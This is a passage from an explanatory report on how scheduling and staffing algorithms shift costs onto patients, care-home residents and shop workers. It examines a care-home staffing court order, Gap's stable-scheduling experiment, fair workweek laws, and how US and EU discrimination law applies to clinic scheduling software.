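Gordon and Vu describe a more precise remedy in a court order that an unnamed national operator agreed to in order to settle a case. The operator's software assigns each resident a number of daily care minutes based on their latest assessment. The order requires that care staff's working hours over any two-week period exceed the residents' total assessed care time by at least 20%. The extra 20% covers charting, conversations with colleagues and families, and other work outside residents' assessed care. The order makes exceptions for care that residents refuse and for causes beyond the operator's control.

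If a home has 60 residents who need an average of 70 minutes of care a day, their care takes 70 hours a day. Adding 20% makes 84 hours a day, or 1,176 hours over two weeks.

Under the rule, the operator must roster staff according to residents' assessed needs. If a carer costs $20 an hour, the additional 14 hours a day cost $280, or about $140 a month for each resident, which is 3% of a monthly fee like Walker's.

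A second court order that Gordon and Vu describe imposed a different remedy. It required an operator to stop implying that assessments alone determine staffing, and to state in its contracts that it does not guarantee any resident a specific number of minutes of care. Future residents will be less likely to be misled, but the operator can comply without adding any hours of care.

### How a home could comply and still be short-staffed

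The weak point of the 20% rule is that the operator decides how many minutes each resident needs. The next table shows what happens if the 60 residents need 70 hours of care a day but the operator assesses their needs as lower.

| Average assessed minutes per resident | Required staff hours a day | Required hours over two weeks | Daily hours left for other work after 70 hours of care |
|---|---|---|---|
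| 70 | 84 | 1,176 | 14 |
| 65 | 78 | 1,092 | 8 |
| 60 | 72 | 1,008 | 2 |
| 55 | 66 | 924 | 4 too few |

If an assessment is one-sixth too low, at about 58 minutes, the care it leaves out takes up the whole allowance. If it is any lower, staff could not deliver all the care even if they never wrote a note or spoke to a relative, but the home would still comply.

Fees partly protect residents from having their needs under-recorded, because an operator that records fewer needs may have to charge less. Brookdale charged one group of residents extra for each service, such as $156 a month for laying out clothes and toiletries, and a former director said that the company encouraged managers to find more to charge for. But the fee depends on which services a resident gets, while staffing depends on how many minutes the software assigns to each service. An operator that cut the standard time for a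 shower from 20 minutes to 15 could keep the same fee and schedule fewer carers without falsifying an assessment. Basing standard times on residents without dementia would have the same effect by accident.

The two-week total also lets a home understaff weekends. A home could provide 90 hours on each of ten weekdays and 69 on each of four weekend days. This meets the total of 1,176 hours exactly, but every weekend day falls short of the 70 hours needed for care alone. The rule also does not require anyone to be present in each building at night.

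Two further details could weaken it. Brookdale uses "universal caregivers", who clean, do laundry and serve meals as well as give care. If carers at the 60-resident home spent one hour in eight on such chores, the chores would take up 10.5 of the 14 extra hours. The exception for refused care particularly endangers residents with dementia, since a hurried carer may record a refusal that more patience would have overcome.

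A stricter version could set the minimum for each shift and building and count only the hours that carers spend on care. It would also need standard times that the operator does not control. An independent assessor could check these times with the original method, using a stopwatch to time enough showers with residents who have dementia in a sample of homes.

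## Shift-scheduling software in shops

Shops, like assisted-living homes, use software to calculate how many people they need on a shift. But a shop's software can also revise the schedule as demand changes, so hourly workers bear much of the cost when a forecast is wrong.

### From customer traffic to shifts

Just-in-time scheduling fits staff hours closely to the number of customers a shop expects. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how large retailers do it. To plan week 20, the finance department takes the store's sales or traffic from week 20 of the previous year and adjusts the figure for business trends and the weather. A formula then converts expected sales into hours of labour. The software gives these hours to full-time workers first, then divides the rest among many part-timers according to their stated availability.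 *How to Make Demand Forecasting Your Competitive Advantage*, a guide from the vendor Fourth, describes sales forecasts that change every 15 minutes between the lunch and dinner rushes.

Matching staffing closely to expected demand saves wages and can shorten queues. But a forecast for tomorrow is usually more accurate than one for two weeks ahead, so a shop that wants the closest match has a reason to post schedules late and keep changing them. Workers then get short notice, cancelled shifts and pay that varies from week to week.

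Suppose a clothes shop schedules five people from 1 pm to 7 pm at $16 an hour, which is 30 hours of work. It rains, and the shop needs only 22 hours. If the schedule is fixed, the shop pays $480, of which $128 is for time it did not need. If the manager can send two people home four hours early, the shop pays $352 and the two workers lose $64 each, so they bear the $128 cost of the forecast error instead of the shop. If one of them paid a babysitter $50 for the afternoon, she earns $32 and ends the day $18 worse off than if she had not gone to work.

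When more customers come than expected, a shop with a fixed schedule loses sales, while a shop that uses on-call shifts can bring in another worker at a few hours' notice. If the shop needs that worker one afternoon in four, she keeps four afternoons free and gets paid for one.

### What workers report

The Shift Project, a series of surveys led by the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett, provides much of the evidence on these schedules. It recruits workers through Facebook and Instagram advertisements aimed at employees of particular chains. *Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) used responses from 87,123 hourly workers at 217 large retail and food-service firms between 2017 and 2023. Workers report how much notice they get and whether, in the past month, they had a shift cancelled or its timing changed, were on call, or worked a "clopening",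 which means closing the shop and opening it again less than 11 hours later.

*How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) found that 59% of service workers surveyed from 2023 to 2025 regularly got less than two weeks' notice of their schedules. In the month before the survey, 63% had the timing of a shift changed, 42% worked a clopening (a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next day), 26% were on call and 15% had a shift cancelled. An earlier brief from the Shift Project found that workers' hours varied by an average of 32% between their longest and shortest weeks in a month.

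Only about 1.1% of people who see an advertisement complete the survey, and people with bad schedules may be more eager to answer. Schneider and colleagues found that responses closely match government surveys on wages and scheduling, so a large bias is less likely but still possible.

Women of colour have the most unstable schedules, according to Shift Project data reported by Fortune (2021). The *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) found that 70% of Black workers, 61% of Hispanic workers and 38% of white workers surveyed at Gap clothing stores had recently struggled to afford enough food or balanced meals. But men were more likely to have struggled (61%) than women (47%). Fathers were also more likely than mothers to have cancelled something important to their child because of work, perhaps because mothers were already fitting their jobs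 around their children.

Unstable schedules are also associated with poorer health and wellbeing. In a sample of 27,792 workers, Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, found that schedules were more strongly related to health and wellbeing than hourly wages were. Their later review links unstable schedules to worse sleep, difficulty arranging good childcare, and more anger and sadness in workers' children. Soon's *How Do You Judge a Scheduling Study?*, an article on a scheduling website, describes a Shift Project estimate that the risk of hunger is 23% for workers with the most stable schedules and 50% for those with the least stable, after adjusting for wages, income and hours. These are associations, and some of the hardship may have come first, because a worker who is short of money may have to accept a job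 with bad hours.

### How much of this is the software's doing?

The survey records what happened to a worker's shifts, but not whether a program or a manager was responsible. Two workers at different chains could give identical answers even if an aggressive optimizer set one's schedule and a manager with a tight labour budget wrote the other's by hand. To isolate the software's effect, a chain could introduce the software in randomly chosen stores and compare their schedules with those in the rest.

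The research at Gap suggests that much of the instability begins at headquarters. Week-to-week changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in stores' weekly payroll hours. Some of the rest may come from poor forecasts, because a store's hours will not match its traffic if it staffs for customers who never arrive. But managers mainly blamed headquarters, which moved promotions, misreported deliveries and announced executives' visits at short notice. One manager had four days to add 100 to 150 hours of work before a visit.

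Gap's managers also changed the software's schedules, often because it ignored workers' skills. At another retailer, managers edited 70% of the schedules. But Gap's managers had little control over how much labour they could schedule, because headquarters set the labour budget. Stores that exceeded it appeared in red in an email to the whole district.

The software made some problems worse. Managers could not easily copy one week's schedule into the next, so workers' shifts changed even when the store's needs had not. But the software could also enforce better practice. When Gap decided to end on-call shifts in 2015, it changed the program so that managers could not enter them, and the practice stopped immediately. Giving workers two weeks' notice of their schedules depended on managers' cooperation and took longer to establish. Three stores that changed managers often mostly failed to do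 it.

### The Gap experiment

Williams and colleagues tested steadier schedules in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. They assigned 25 stores at random and kept three pilot stores in the treatment group, which gave 19 treatment stores and 9 controls. All the stores had already adopted two weeks' notice and ended on-call shifts, so the experiment did not test either change. Managers in the treatment stores agreed to try five more:

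- Shifts start and finish at standard times.
- Workers have the same shifts from week to week where possible.
- A core group of part-timers can expect at least 20 hours a week.
- Workers can swap shifts through a phone app without asking a manager.
- Stores that seem understaffed at certain times get extra hours, which headquarters pays for.

The gains were large for a retailer. *Doing Well by Doing Good*, the journal article on the experiment, estimates that sales rose by 3.3%, hours of labour fell by 1.8% and sales per hour rose by 5.1%. These figures compare all the treatment stores with all the controls, whether or not managers made the changes. The 2018 report gave a higher figure, 7%, for median sales and estimated $2.9 million in extra revenue over 35 weeks, for about $31,200 in extra staffing. That estimate is of revenue, not profit, and leaves out the time managers spent making the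 changes.

The experiment tested the five changes together, and 13 of the 19 treatment stores received extra staff hours. More staff at busy times could explain some of the additional sales, even though total hours fell. The experiment also did not test a better optimizer, because Gap's software kept producing schedules as before, and managers usually overrode some or all of them.

Workers gained less than might be expected from the sales figures. Their hours became only slightly more regular, and most did not get more hours, although about half of the part-timers wanted them. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* attributes the fall in labour mainly to fewer late arrivals, since stores did not schedule fewer hours. Self-rated sleep quality improved by 6% to 8%, but the researchers found few other average effects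 on health. Evidence for Action reports that stress fell among parents and people with a second job. Experienced workers were less likely to leave, but overall turnover did not change.

Advance notice alone may help less. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* describes an earlier experiment in which managers posted schedules further ahead, but workers did not find them more predictable. One reason was that managers posted them at the beginning of each month, so workers still had only a few days' notice of the first shifts.

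### Why an optimizer would miss the gain

A scheduling program that minimises wages treats sales as fixed, so it cannot identify schedules that would increase them. Suppose it forecasts $10,000 of sales for a week at a clothes shop and allows one hour of labour for every $125, or 80 hours. A 3.3% rise in sales would bring in another $330. If the shop keeps 40% of that after paying for the clothes, it gains $132, slightly more than the $128 it would save by cutting eight hours at $16 an hour.

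The forecast can then hide the mistake, because it may predict sales accurately, but only for a shop with too few staff. If thin staffing loses the shop 5% of its sales, next year's forecast starts from $9,500 and allows only 76 hours.

The calculation left out other costs. Researchers estimated that turnover at another retailer cost as much as 20% of payroll. Short, unpredictable hours attract people who can work only at certain times, and 49% of Gap's part-timers had a second job that limited when they could come in. Managers also spent hours rewriting schedules. One manager of a medium-sized store spent three to four hours a week on this before the experiment and an hour and a half once shifts were steadier.

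A retailer could add these costs to the objective, but it would first have to estimate them. In *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) analysed 280 million shifts at 20 retail chains and found that the causes of turnover differed from site to site. For example, workers might leave one shop mainly because of short rests and another mainly because of refused requests for time off.

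Even a perfect estimate of these costs would cover only the firm's losses. The $50 a worker pays a babysitter affects the shop if it makes her quit or arrive late, but not if it only leaves her with less money for food. An optimizer that maximises profit would therefore still shift that cost to her.

### Putting a price on late changes

Predictable-scheduling laws, also called fair workweek laws, make employers pay some of these costs. San Francisco introduced the first in 2015, and nine other American jurisdictions have followed. Most require large chains to post schedules 14 days ahead and to pay workers for later changes. The National Women's Law Center's *Schedules Can Work* (2026) points out that employers can still make late changes but must bear more of the cost.

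In Seattle, Oregon and Los Angeles, a worker gets an extra hour's pay if the employer changes the time of a shift, and half pay for hours the employer cuts. New York City's law for fast-food workers sets flat payments of $10 to $15 for a changed time and $20 to $75 for a cancelled or shortened shift. Most of the laws also let workers refuse a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning, and give them extra pay if they accept.

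The next table applies three rules to the rainy afternoon, assuming the shop sends two people home four hours early. The shop saves money by sending a worker home only if an hour of her time is worth less than the amount in the last column.

| Pay for lost hours | Shop's wage bill | Loss to each worker sent home | Shop saves if her hour is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $352 | $64 | $16 |
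| Half | $416 | $32 | $8 |
| Full | $480 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose a worker could spend the quiet afternoon tidying shelves, which is worth $10 an hour to the shop. A manager would send her home under the first rule but keep her under the second. The payment therefore changes the decision as well as compensating the worker. An optimizer can include it in the objective like any other cost.

If employers had to pay only for cutting shifts, they would have an incentive to schedule too few people and call in more later. The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* explains that payments for adding shifts have the opposite effect, so the two payments can cancel out and leave employment unchanged.

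### What the laws have changed

Scheduling laws have had their clearest effect on notice. Schneider and colleagues compared workers covered by these laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Philadelphia and Chicago with workers in places without them, before and after each law took effect. The share with at least two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points, from a baseline of 45%. Clopenings fell by 8 points and changes of shift time by 7. The researchers found no significant effect on cancelled shifts, on-call shifts or weekly hours, and no sign that employers cut wages or benefits in response.

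Employers' records show a similar pattern in Los Angeles. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, by Kwon and Raman, used data from seven retail chains and found that the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%. A separate Shift Project survey in the city found that the share of retail workers with less than two weeks' notice fell by 18 percentage points. But in the chains' records, start times and hours were no more consistent than before. This is to be expected, since an employer can schedule someone for 30 hours one week and 12 the next without paying extra, provided it posts both weeks in time.

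In Seattle, the law also seems to have improved workers' lives. Harknett and colleagues (2021) found that the share of workers who slept well rose by 11 percentage points and the share with at least one material hardship fell by 10, with no significant effect on psychological distress. The drop in hardship is surprisingly large, because the share with two weeks' notice rose by only 11 points. Either nearly everyone who gained notice escaped hardship, or the law's other provisions helped a great deal. The study had little data from before the law, so a chance difference between cities is harder to rule out.

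The law in Emeryville, California, had a more mixed effect on working parents. *The Effects of the Emeryville Fair Workweek Ordinance on the Daily Lives* (Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley, 2022) found that parents had fewer schedule surprises and less trouble sleeping. They worked fewer but longer days, and their total hours hardly changed.

Some findings are less favourable. One group of researchers concluded from interviews with 98 workers in Oregon that the state's scheduling law was broadly ineffective. Gruber (2026) found no overall effect there on employment or hours in the industries she studied, but in some of her models men's employment and hours rose while women's fell. Managers may think men are easier to schedule under the rules, or men may be more willing to accept illegal late changes. If the result holds up, the law shifted some jobs and hours from women to men, which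 an average over all workers would not show.

Yelowitz (2022) found that four of the laws raised part-time work by 9 percentage points, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs. He had to assume people worked in the city where they lived, so he may have misclassified many of them. Kwon and Raman found no increase in part-time work in their records from Los Angeles. Pickens and Sojourner's *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes* (2026) found no effect on fast-food employment in New York City, where schedules improved most. An earlier version of Kwon and Raman's paper reported a 12% fall in hiring in Philadelphia, but the published version covers only Los Angeles, where hiring did not fall.

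Enforcement may explain much of the difference between places. The share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 25 percentage points in New York City, which has won the largest settlements from employers, but by only about 5 in Philadelphia. In Chicago, where the law took effect early in the pandemic and the city had delayed some of its enforcement, shift-time changes and cancellations rose slightly.

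Employers often do not pay what they owe under fair workweek laws when they cut a shift. Lambert, Henly and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers in and around Chicago, Seattle and New York City for *How are Municipal Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground*. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers' and managers' experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* reports that fewer than a third of the covered workers who were sent home early received partial pay for the lost hours, about the same share as among workers the laws didn't cover. If a shop owes half pay but pays it only a third of the time, cutting an hour from a $16-an-hour worker's shift costs it $2.67 on average instead of $8. That may be why the five laws had no measurable effect on cancellations.

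New York City does more than make fast-food employers pay for schedule changes. Since 2021, they have had to give workers regular schedules, and cannot cut a worker's hours by more than 15% without the worker's consent or a genuine economic reason. These rules limit how much hours can vary, which advance notice alone does not. Comparing employers' shift records from before and after 2021 could show whether the rules have made workers' hours steadier.

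## What discrimination law says about these systems

Scheduling laws for shop workers make employers pay for late changes, whoever has to work the changed shift, but discrimination law applies only if a burden is connected to a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Low income is not a protected characteristic under US federal discrimination law. A patient who gets a worse appointment because she is poor therefore has a claim only if the practice also disadvantages a protected group.

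### Intent and effect

A clinic discriminates intentionally if it treats patients differently because of their race. A practice has a disparate impact if it ignores race but burdens one racial group more than others. Suppose a clinic double-books every patient with a no-show score above 40%, and 30% of its Black patients and 20% of its other patients have scores that high. Black patients are then one and a half times as likely to be double-booked, although nobody considered their race. Most of the burdens these algorithms shift onto vulnerable groups are disparate impacts, because the algorithms are designed to reduce idle time or wages and the harm to a group is a side effect.

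In a 1979 case about a public hiring preference for veterans, most of whom were men, the Supreme Court held that officials discriminate intentionally only if they choose a policy because of its effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect is not enough. Under this test, a clerk who skips patients with foreign-sounding names discriminates intentionally, but a manager who keeps scheduling software to save the doctor's time usually does not, even if the manager knows that Black patients wait longer.

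A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. First, the complainant shows that a specific practice causes the disparity. The organisation then shows that the practice serves a legitimate need. The complainant can still win by showing that another practice would serve that need about as well with less disparity. Scheduling research helps with this last step because it measures how the alternatives perform. A court could ask, for example, whether a clinic can reasonably accept the 4% loss of schedule quality that came with the race-unaware objective. The first step would be harder, since a complainant would need waiting times from her own clinic.

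### Hoffman and Podgurski's argument

*Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination in Health Care* (Hoffman and Podgurski, 2020) argues that biased medical algorithms can violate two federal laws. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, as nearly all hospitals do. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programmes on those grounds and on the basis of sex, age or disability.

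Hoffman, a law professor, and Podgurski, a computer scientist, define an algorithm as fair if minority and majority patients benefit equally, if it is equally accurate for both, and if it allocates resources to them proportionately. They use Epic's no-show score, and the UCSF team's warning about overbooking with it, to show that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination even when its data are accurate and representative. Such a score could be equally accurate for both groups and still fail the tests of equal benefit and proportionate allocation.

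The example is stronger as a criticism of the software than as a legal case, because UCSF never measured the harm. It also concerns poverty, so a patient suing under Title VI would have to show that the burden fell unequally by race.

Patients also have little chance of bringing such a case themselves. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that private individuals cannot sue to enforce an agency's regulations against disparate impact. Patients could still complain to the agency, which could investigate and, as a last resort, withhold federal money. According to The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm*, Hoffman and Podgurski think Section 1557 does not allow lawsuits over unintentional discrimination either.

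They suggest that Congress create a right to sue under Section 1557. This would be a more modest change than amending Title VI, which would allow such lawsuits far beyond health care. They also support the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make organisations track and report the harmful effects of their software.

A right to sue might help patients less with long waits than with refused treatment. An extra half-hour in the waiting room costs a worker who earns $16 an hour about $8 in pay, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people who sue under Section 1557 cannot recover damages for emotional distress. Few lawyers would take that case for one patient. A group of patients seeking a court order to change the schedule would have a better reason to sue.

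### The 2024 rule on patient care tools

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies Section 1557 directly to algorithms. Under 45 CFR 92.210, federally funded health providers must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) defines these as any automated or non-automated tools that a provider uses "to support clinical decision-making". Since 1 May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

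Section 92.210 mostly does not cover ordinary appointment scheduling. HHS explains in the rule's preamble that the section does not apply to patient scheduling or to "employment and staffing-related activities" when these are unrelated to clinical decisions affecting patient care. Software that orders a waiting list by medical urgency would probably still be covered because it supports a clinical decision, but a no-show score used only to choose which patients share a slot probably would not be, even if the doctor then hurries. HHS mentioned research suggesting that scheduling tools can lead to rushed and inadequate care for poorer patients, and asked for comments on whether to extend 92.210 to these tools. As of July 2026, the definition was still limited to clinical decision-making.

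Whether 92.210 covers a hospital bed tool depends on the kind of decision it supports. HHS gives a crisis-standards triage flowchart as an example of a covered tool, even if staff use it on paper. Such a flowchart may discriminate if, for instance, it screens out disabled people without assessing each person's health. HHS does not mention everyday bed management in its discussion of 92.210. A forecast that helps a doctor decide whether a patient is ready to leave would fit the definition, but a list used only to set the order in which case managers help patients is harder to classify. The preamble counts some administrative decisions about groups of patients as covered uses, but it also lists resource allocation among the uses on which HHS wanted comments.

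Section 1557 still applies to tools outside 92.210. Its general ban on discrimination covers all the operations of a federally funded hospital, clinic or nursing facility, and HHS acknowledges that administrative tools may violate it. But the specific duty in 92.210 to look for discrimination does not extend to a clinic's scheduling software.

Even if HHS extended that duty to scheduling, some no-show scores would fall outside it. Providers must look for tools that directly measure protected characteristics, such as age, but they need not find every tool that does so through proxy variables, so a score based on postcode and past no-shows could go unexamined. HHS maintains that discrimination through proxies is still unlawful. It also declined to make providers tell patients which tools they use, so a patient in a shared slot may never learn that she was put there because of a score.

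Providers that find a problem get little guidance on how to fix it. HHS did not require a particular remedy and intends to judge efforts case by case, considering each provider's size and resources. *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms* (Cary, Zink and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 109 articles and found no consensus on a best practice. Only one article presented a method applied in clinical practice. One common method was to change the objective function, but this usually meant the objective used to train a prediction model. A clinic could make that change without changing its scheduling objective.

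Section 92.210 has survived the main legal challenge to the 2024 rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force, and 92.210 is not listed among those affected.

### The retreat from disparate-impact enforcement

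Federal enforcement has changed more than the 2024 rule has. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations that December. The Commerce Department made the same argument in a rule in the Federal Register (2026), quoting *Sandoval* and noting that Congress has never added disparate impact to Title VI. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

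On 23 July 2026, HHS announced that its Office for Civil Rights will now enforce Title VI only against intentional discrimination, although it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that HHS issued the rule without notice and comment, and that it took effect immediately. Because *Sandoval* had already barred private disparate-impact suits under Title VI, patients can no longer use the law to challenge an unintended gap in waiting times.

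HHS argues that the old regulations encouraged hospitals to make decisions by race to improve their statistics. The scheduling research gives this argument some support, because the most efficient way Samorani and colleagues found to close the racial gap in waiting times was to include race in the algorithm's objective. But clinics can also narrow the gap without using race, and they have less reason to measure it if they aren't liable for it.

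The July rule's effect on Section 1557 is unclear. Section 1557's ban on race discrimination comes from Title VI, so HHS could argue that both now cover only intentional discrimination. HHS's announcement does not address this.

The rule does not change disability law, which requires providers to make reasonable modifications for disabled patients. A frail man whose booked ride leaves at a fixed time could ask for a slot he does not have to share. He would not need statistics about other patients, so this may be the most practical claim a patient has against a scheduling system, though it helps only people who know they can ask.

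Shop workers have a firmer basis for a disparate-impact claim than patients do. They can sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, and an agency cannot repeal its ban on unjustified disparate impact because the ban is in the statute. Black workers could in principle challenge software that gave them the least stable hours, but they would have to show which practice caused the difference. That is difficult when headquarters, managers and software all affect the schedule. The care-home residents' class actions relied largely on claims about misleading statements and disability access, not on disparate impact by race.

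Patients in some states can also bring claims under state anti-discrimination law. Schmidt's *State Law Alternatives for Medicaid Enforcement* examines these claims as a way to improve access to care for people with low incomes. In California, section 11135 of the Government Code prohibits discrimination in state-funded programmes, including through disparate impact, and people can sue for a court order. The section should cover appointment scheduling at a hospital that takes state money.

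### Can a clinic use race to equalise waiting?

The race-aware objective was the most effective way to close the waiting gap, but it works by letting race affect who gets which slot. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, that the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. The Court did not consider medical appointments, but it relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public hospitals. It applies the same standard under Title VI, which binds private hospitals that take federal money.

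Under that standard, known as strict scrutiny, an organisation that treats people differently by race needs a compelling reason and must show that it cannot achieve its aim without using race. A clinic could point to real differences from the Harvard case, where the Court objected that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were impossible to measure and had no logical end point. A clinic can measure a waiting gap in minutes, and the race-aware objective stops favouring a group once the average waits are equal. The objective also corrects a disparity that the clinic's own software creates.

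The case against the race-aware objective is probably stronger. Good slots are limited, like university places, so giving one to a patient means refusing it to another. When two patients have nearly equal no-show scores, race may decide who gets the better slot. The Court has accepted remedying past discrimination as a compelling reason, but only for specific discrimination that broke the law. Under HHS's new Title VI rule, an unintended gap does not break the law. The clinic would also have to explain why it did not use the race-unaware objective. It could answer that the race-unaware objective leaves part of the gap and costs more, but a court might consider that objective good enough.

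The 2024 rule offers a clinic little protection. It allows voluntary steps to overcome limited participation by a racial group, but only "nondiscriminatory" ones. HHS is also using the same laws against institutions it accuses of discriminating in selection. In September, HHS (2026) announced that admissions at Duke University's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557. An American clinic that adopted the race-aware objective now would take a serious legal risk.

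Measuring waits by race is much safer because it does not change any patient's appointment. A clinic could record each group's average wait and, if its software produces a gap, look for a remedy that does not use race.

### Income, distance and predicted waiting

A rule that leaves race out of its objective can still be intentional discrimination if an organisation chose it to favour or disfavour a racial group. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money against using criteria such as geography as substitutes for race. The courts have been more permissive. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, although the school board had wanted more diversity, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. A clinic would be safest with a rule it could defend even if all its patients were the same race.

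Predicted waiting time meets that condition most easily. A very long wait may harm anyone, so a clinic has a reason to protect the patients it expects to wait longest, whatever the effect on racial gaps.

Giving priority by income is also defensible, because hourly workers lose pay while they wait. Suppose 300 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are Black, and 40% of them and 20% of the others are on Medicaid. If the clinic gave Medicaid patients first choice of the good slots, 120 Black patients and 140 others would get priority. Black patients would be twice as likely to benefit, but most beneficiaries would not be Black, which would make it harder to call the rule a substitute for race. The rule would also protect poor white patients, whom the race-aware objective can leave worse off. Samorani and colleagues did not test such a rule, so its effect on the waiting gap is unknown.

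Favouring patients who live far away is lawful on its face but less likely to help. A clinic can reasonably want to spare people with long journeys a further delay. In Toronto, however, families who lived nearer to the hospital missed more appointments. If a clinic with that pattern favoured distant patients, it would often give good slots to people who would have got them anyway because of their low no-show scores.

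### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its main duties to AI systems it lists as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage their risks, examine the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. The list includes systems that triage emergency patients, as well as those that make decisions affecting the terms of people's work, allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or monitor workers' performance.

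Ordinary appointment scheduling is not on the list. The nearest entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care. A double-booked patient is still eligible, so that entry probably would not apply to her. The table compares the Act's coverage with that of the American provision on patient care tools.

| System | 45 CFR 92.210 | EU AI Act's high-risk list |
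|---|---|---|
| Double-booking by no-show score | Probably outside | Not listed |
| Everyday discharge ranking | Unclear | Not listed, but medical-device software may be covered separately |
| Crisis triage by points | Covered, even on paper | Probably covered if an AI system does the triage |
| Care-home staffing formula | Outside unless it supports clinical decisions | Probably not an AI system |
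| Shift scheduling in shops | Outside, since shops are not health programmes | Depends on how the software assigns work |

The Act does not apply to software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It would therefore probably not cover a staffing formula that adds up stopwatch times or a triage score that nurses add up by hand, however much harm either did. Shop scheduling software that gives the best shifts to the workers with the best sales figures should be covered, because it allocates work by behaviour. It is less clear whether the Act covers software that matches staff hours to expected customers and shares them out according to workers' stated availability, although this may cause just as much instability.

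Under the Act as passed, the duties for listed uses apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date that applies to a hospital or shop depends on whether that amendment is in force.

European patients can also bring discrimination claims to court without relying on the AI Act. An EU directive from 2000 prohibits indirect discrimination (the European term for disparate impact) by race or ethnic origin, including in health care. If a neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, the hospital must show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Patients do not have to prove intent. A court could therefore ask a clinic with a 30% waiting gap why it had not chosen a schedule that saved nearly as much of the doctor's time and made the waits more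 equal.

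## How the harms were found, and how the cases compare

The table compares the six main cases.

| Case | Measure optimized | Who bears the cost | Source of harm | How it came to light | Strength of evidence | Repair tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-booking at a specialty clinic | Patients' waiting plus the doctor's idle time and overtime | Black patients who attend | Accurate scores that lead to worse slots | Researchers ran past bookings through an optimizer | Strong for the mechanism; the 30% gap is a calculation for one clinic | New objectives, tested on past records |
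| No-show score at UCSF | Use of clinic time | Poor and disabled patients | Past hardship raises the score; shared slots mean less time with the doctor | Staff examined the model before using it | A reasoned argument, with no measured harm | Outreach instead of double-booking |
| Discharge ranking in Chicago | Length of stay | Patients from poor or mostly Black neighbourhoods | Accurate forecasts that send help elsewhere | The hospital's own analysts noticed | A credible account without figures | A checklist for new models; equal allocation proposed |
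| Crisis triage scores | Lives or years of life saved | Black and disabled patients, in some hospitals | More severe illness, miscalibration in some data, and points for chronic illness | Advocates objected; researchers applied the rules to past patients | Mixed results between cities, and almost no real use | Fewer points for chronic illness; reserves and lotteries proposed |
| Brookdale's staffing formula | Carers' hours | Residents, especially those with dementia | Standard times that are too short; supervision left out | Former managers, lawsuits and journalists | Good on staffing cuts, weak on how much harm they did | Staffing reports at two homes; another operator accepted a minimum |
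| Shift scheduling in shops | Labour cost for the expected sales | Hourly workers | Workers' losses left out | Surveys of workers and an experiment at Gap | Good on unstable hours, weak on the software's share of the blame | Steadier shifts; payments for late changes |

### Where the cases differ

Better predictions would not help many of these people, because the specialty clinic's scores and Chicago's forecasts could be right for every patient and still put the same people in shared slots or at the bottom of a case manager's list. Other cases do involve errors. Brookdale's standard times were too short for many residents with dementia, and in one national data set SOFA scores overstated Black patients' risk of death relative to White patients'. An operator can correct the standard time for a shower by timing showers, but it would still have to decide how many spare carers to pay for.

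The cases also differ in whether the objective includes the harm. The clinic's objective includes waiting but gives less weight to delays for less reliable patients. As in the five-patient example, giving more weight to everyone's waiting may not help, so the clinic would have to change how the objective combines individual waits. The shop's objective leaves out a worker's babysitting bill. Someone has to notice such a cost and give it a weight or set a limit on it before an optimizer can take it into account.

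Researchers calculated some of the harms, while others actually happened to people. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) mistakenly describes the specialty clinic's calculated gap as longer waits that Black patients experienced. In a calculation, researchers know which rule caused the gap because they change nothing else, but no patient has actually waited. Care-home residents did lose care and shop workers did lose pay, but tight budgets, local managers and staff shortages may have caused much of the loss.

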